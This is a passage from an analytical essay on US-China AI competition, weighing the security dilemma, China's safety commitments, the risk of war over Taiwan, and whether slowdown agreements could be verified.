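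There are signs of this on the Chinese side. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese commentators also suspect that American safety talk is insincere. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Many Americans likewise doubt that Chinese safety talk is sincere.

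Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. In that case, the narrative would become true partly because Americans believed it.

However, the security dilemma may understate the conflict between the two countries. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same Tsinghua collection as Lu, says that the military rivalry over AI "is not simply a 'security dilemma'", because both sides also want to use the technology to gain an advantage. In the example, racing while the other side holds back would then be worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3. Each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, so reassurance would not help. Qi's claim is striking because it appears in a Chinese university publication that argues for cooperation. But Qi was writing about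 military AI, and a country might want better weapons than its rival without wanting to be first to build something that nobody can control.

### Do the commitments make war less likely?

Analysts writing about the danger of a US-China war over AI make limited use of China's commitments, mainly the one on nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that the Lima statement drew "a clear red line" and suggests that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep such assurances, since the Soviet Union once came close to automating a launch and a weaker country that was losing ground might be tempted to do so. Qi calls the statement an important foundation but points out that AI enters military decisions in many places, so keeping humans in control of nuclear launches isn't enough.

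In June 2026, before the two governments agreed to the incident channel, Qi also suggested how such a line could help prevent a war. Qi proposed that it should only establish whether a dangerous AI incident is real and whether it is spreading, and that deciding who was to blame could wait.

The commitments do much less to reduce the danger that one country will attack because it fears the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. A promise to keep AI under human control wouldn't help much then, because the frightened country would be worried about the humans controlling the AI.

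Taiwan's large share of the world's advanced chip production makes all of this worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation reinforce each other until a cornered China looks for leverage in places like the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington could raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan. None of China's AI safety commitments restricts what it may do there.

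Not everyone thinks racing makes war more likely. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### Two ways to be wrong about China

If the United States wrongly trusts China, it slows its own laboratories while Chinese ones carry on in secret. China might then take the lead in hacking, weapons and AI research. The United States could normally close a gap of a few months, but it might not be able to if AI systems were already improving themselves.

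If Washington wrongly dismisses China, it passes up a deal that China would have kept. Both countries then build more dangerous systems, with less time to make them safe and a greater risk of losing control of them. This mistake is harder to notice, because nobody sees the agreement that didn't happen. Someone who thinks racing is justified without an agreement still has reason to look for one. *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong post that sets out a case for racing, calls racing "tremendously regretful" and says people should try to coordinate their way out of it.

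Much cooperation needs hardly any trust, so these drawbacks apply less to it. If China never used the incident channel, the United States would have lost very little by setting it up. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three Americans who discussed loss of control with Chinese experts in April 2026, wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that common cause on such risks "is not a concession".

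An agreement to slow down is different, because a country that kept it while the other cheated could lose a great deal. Verification would reduce that loss. In the example above, the United States gets 0 if it holds back while China races. Suppose inspectors would catch China early enough for the United States to start racing again and get 1.5 instead. The United States would then need to be only one-third confident that China will hold back, down from two-thirds. At 50 percent confidence, it would race without inspections and hold back with them, even though China's intentions are the same in both cases.

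Thorbecke applies a modest version of this idea to the current talks. She thinks they should aim for each side to learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, that suspicion can't become an excuse for reckless acceleration. That would be useful, but a slowdown would need much more.

Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone could verify limits on AI development, and whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors of large data centres would then miss some of the work, so a deal that relied on them might last only a limited time.
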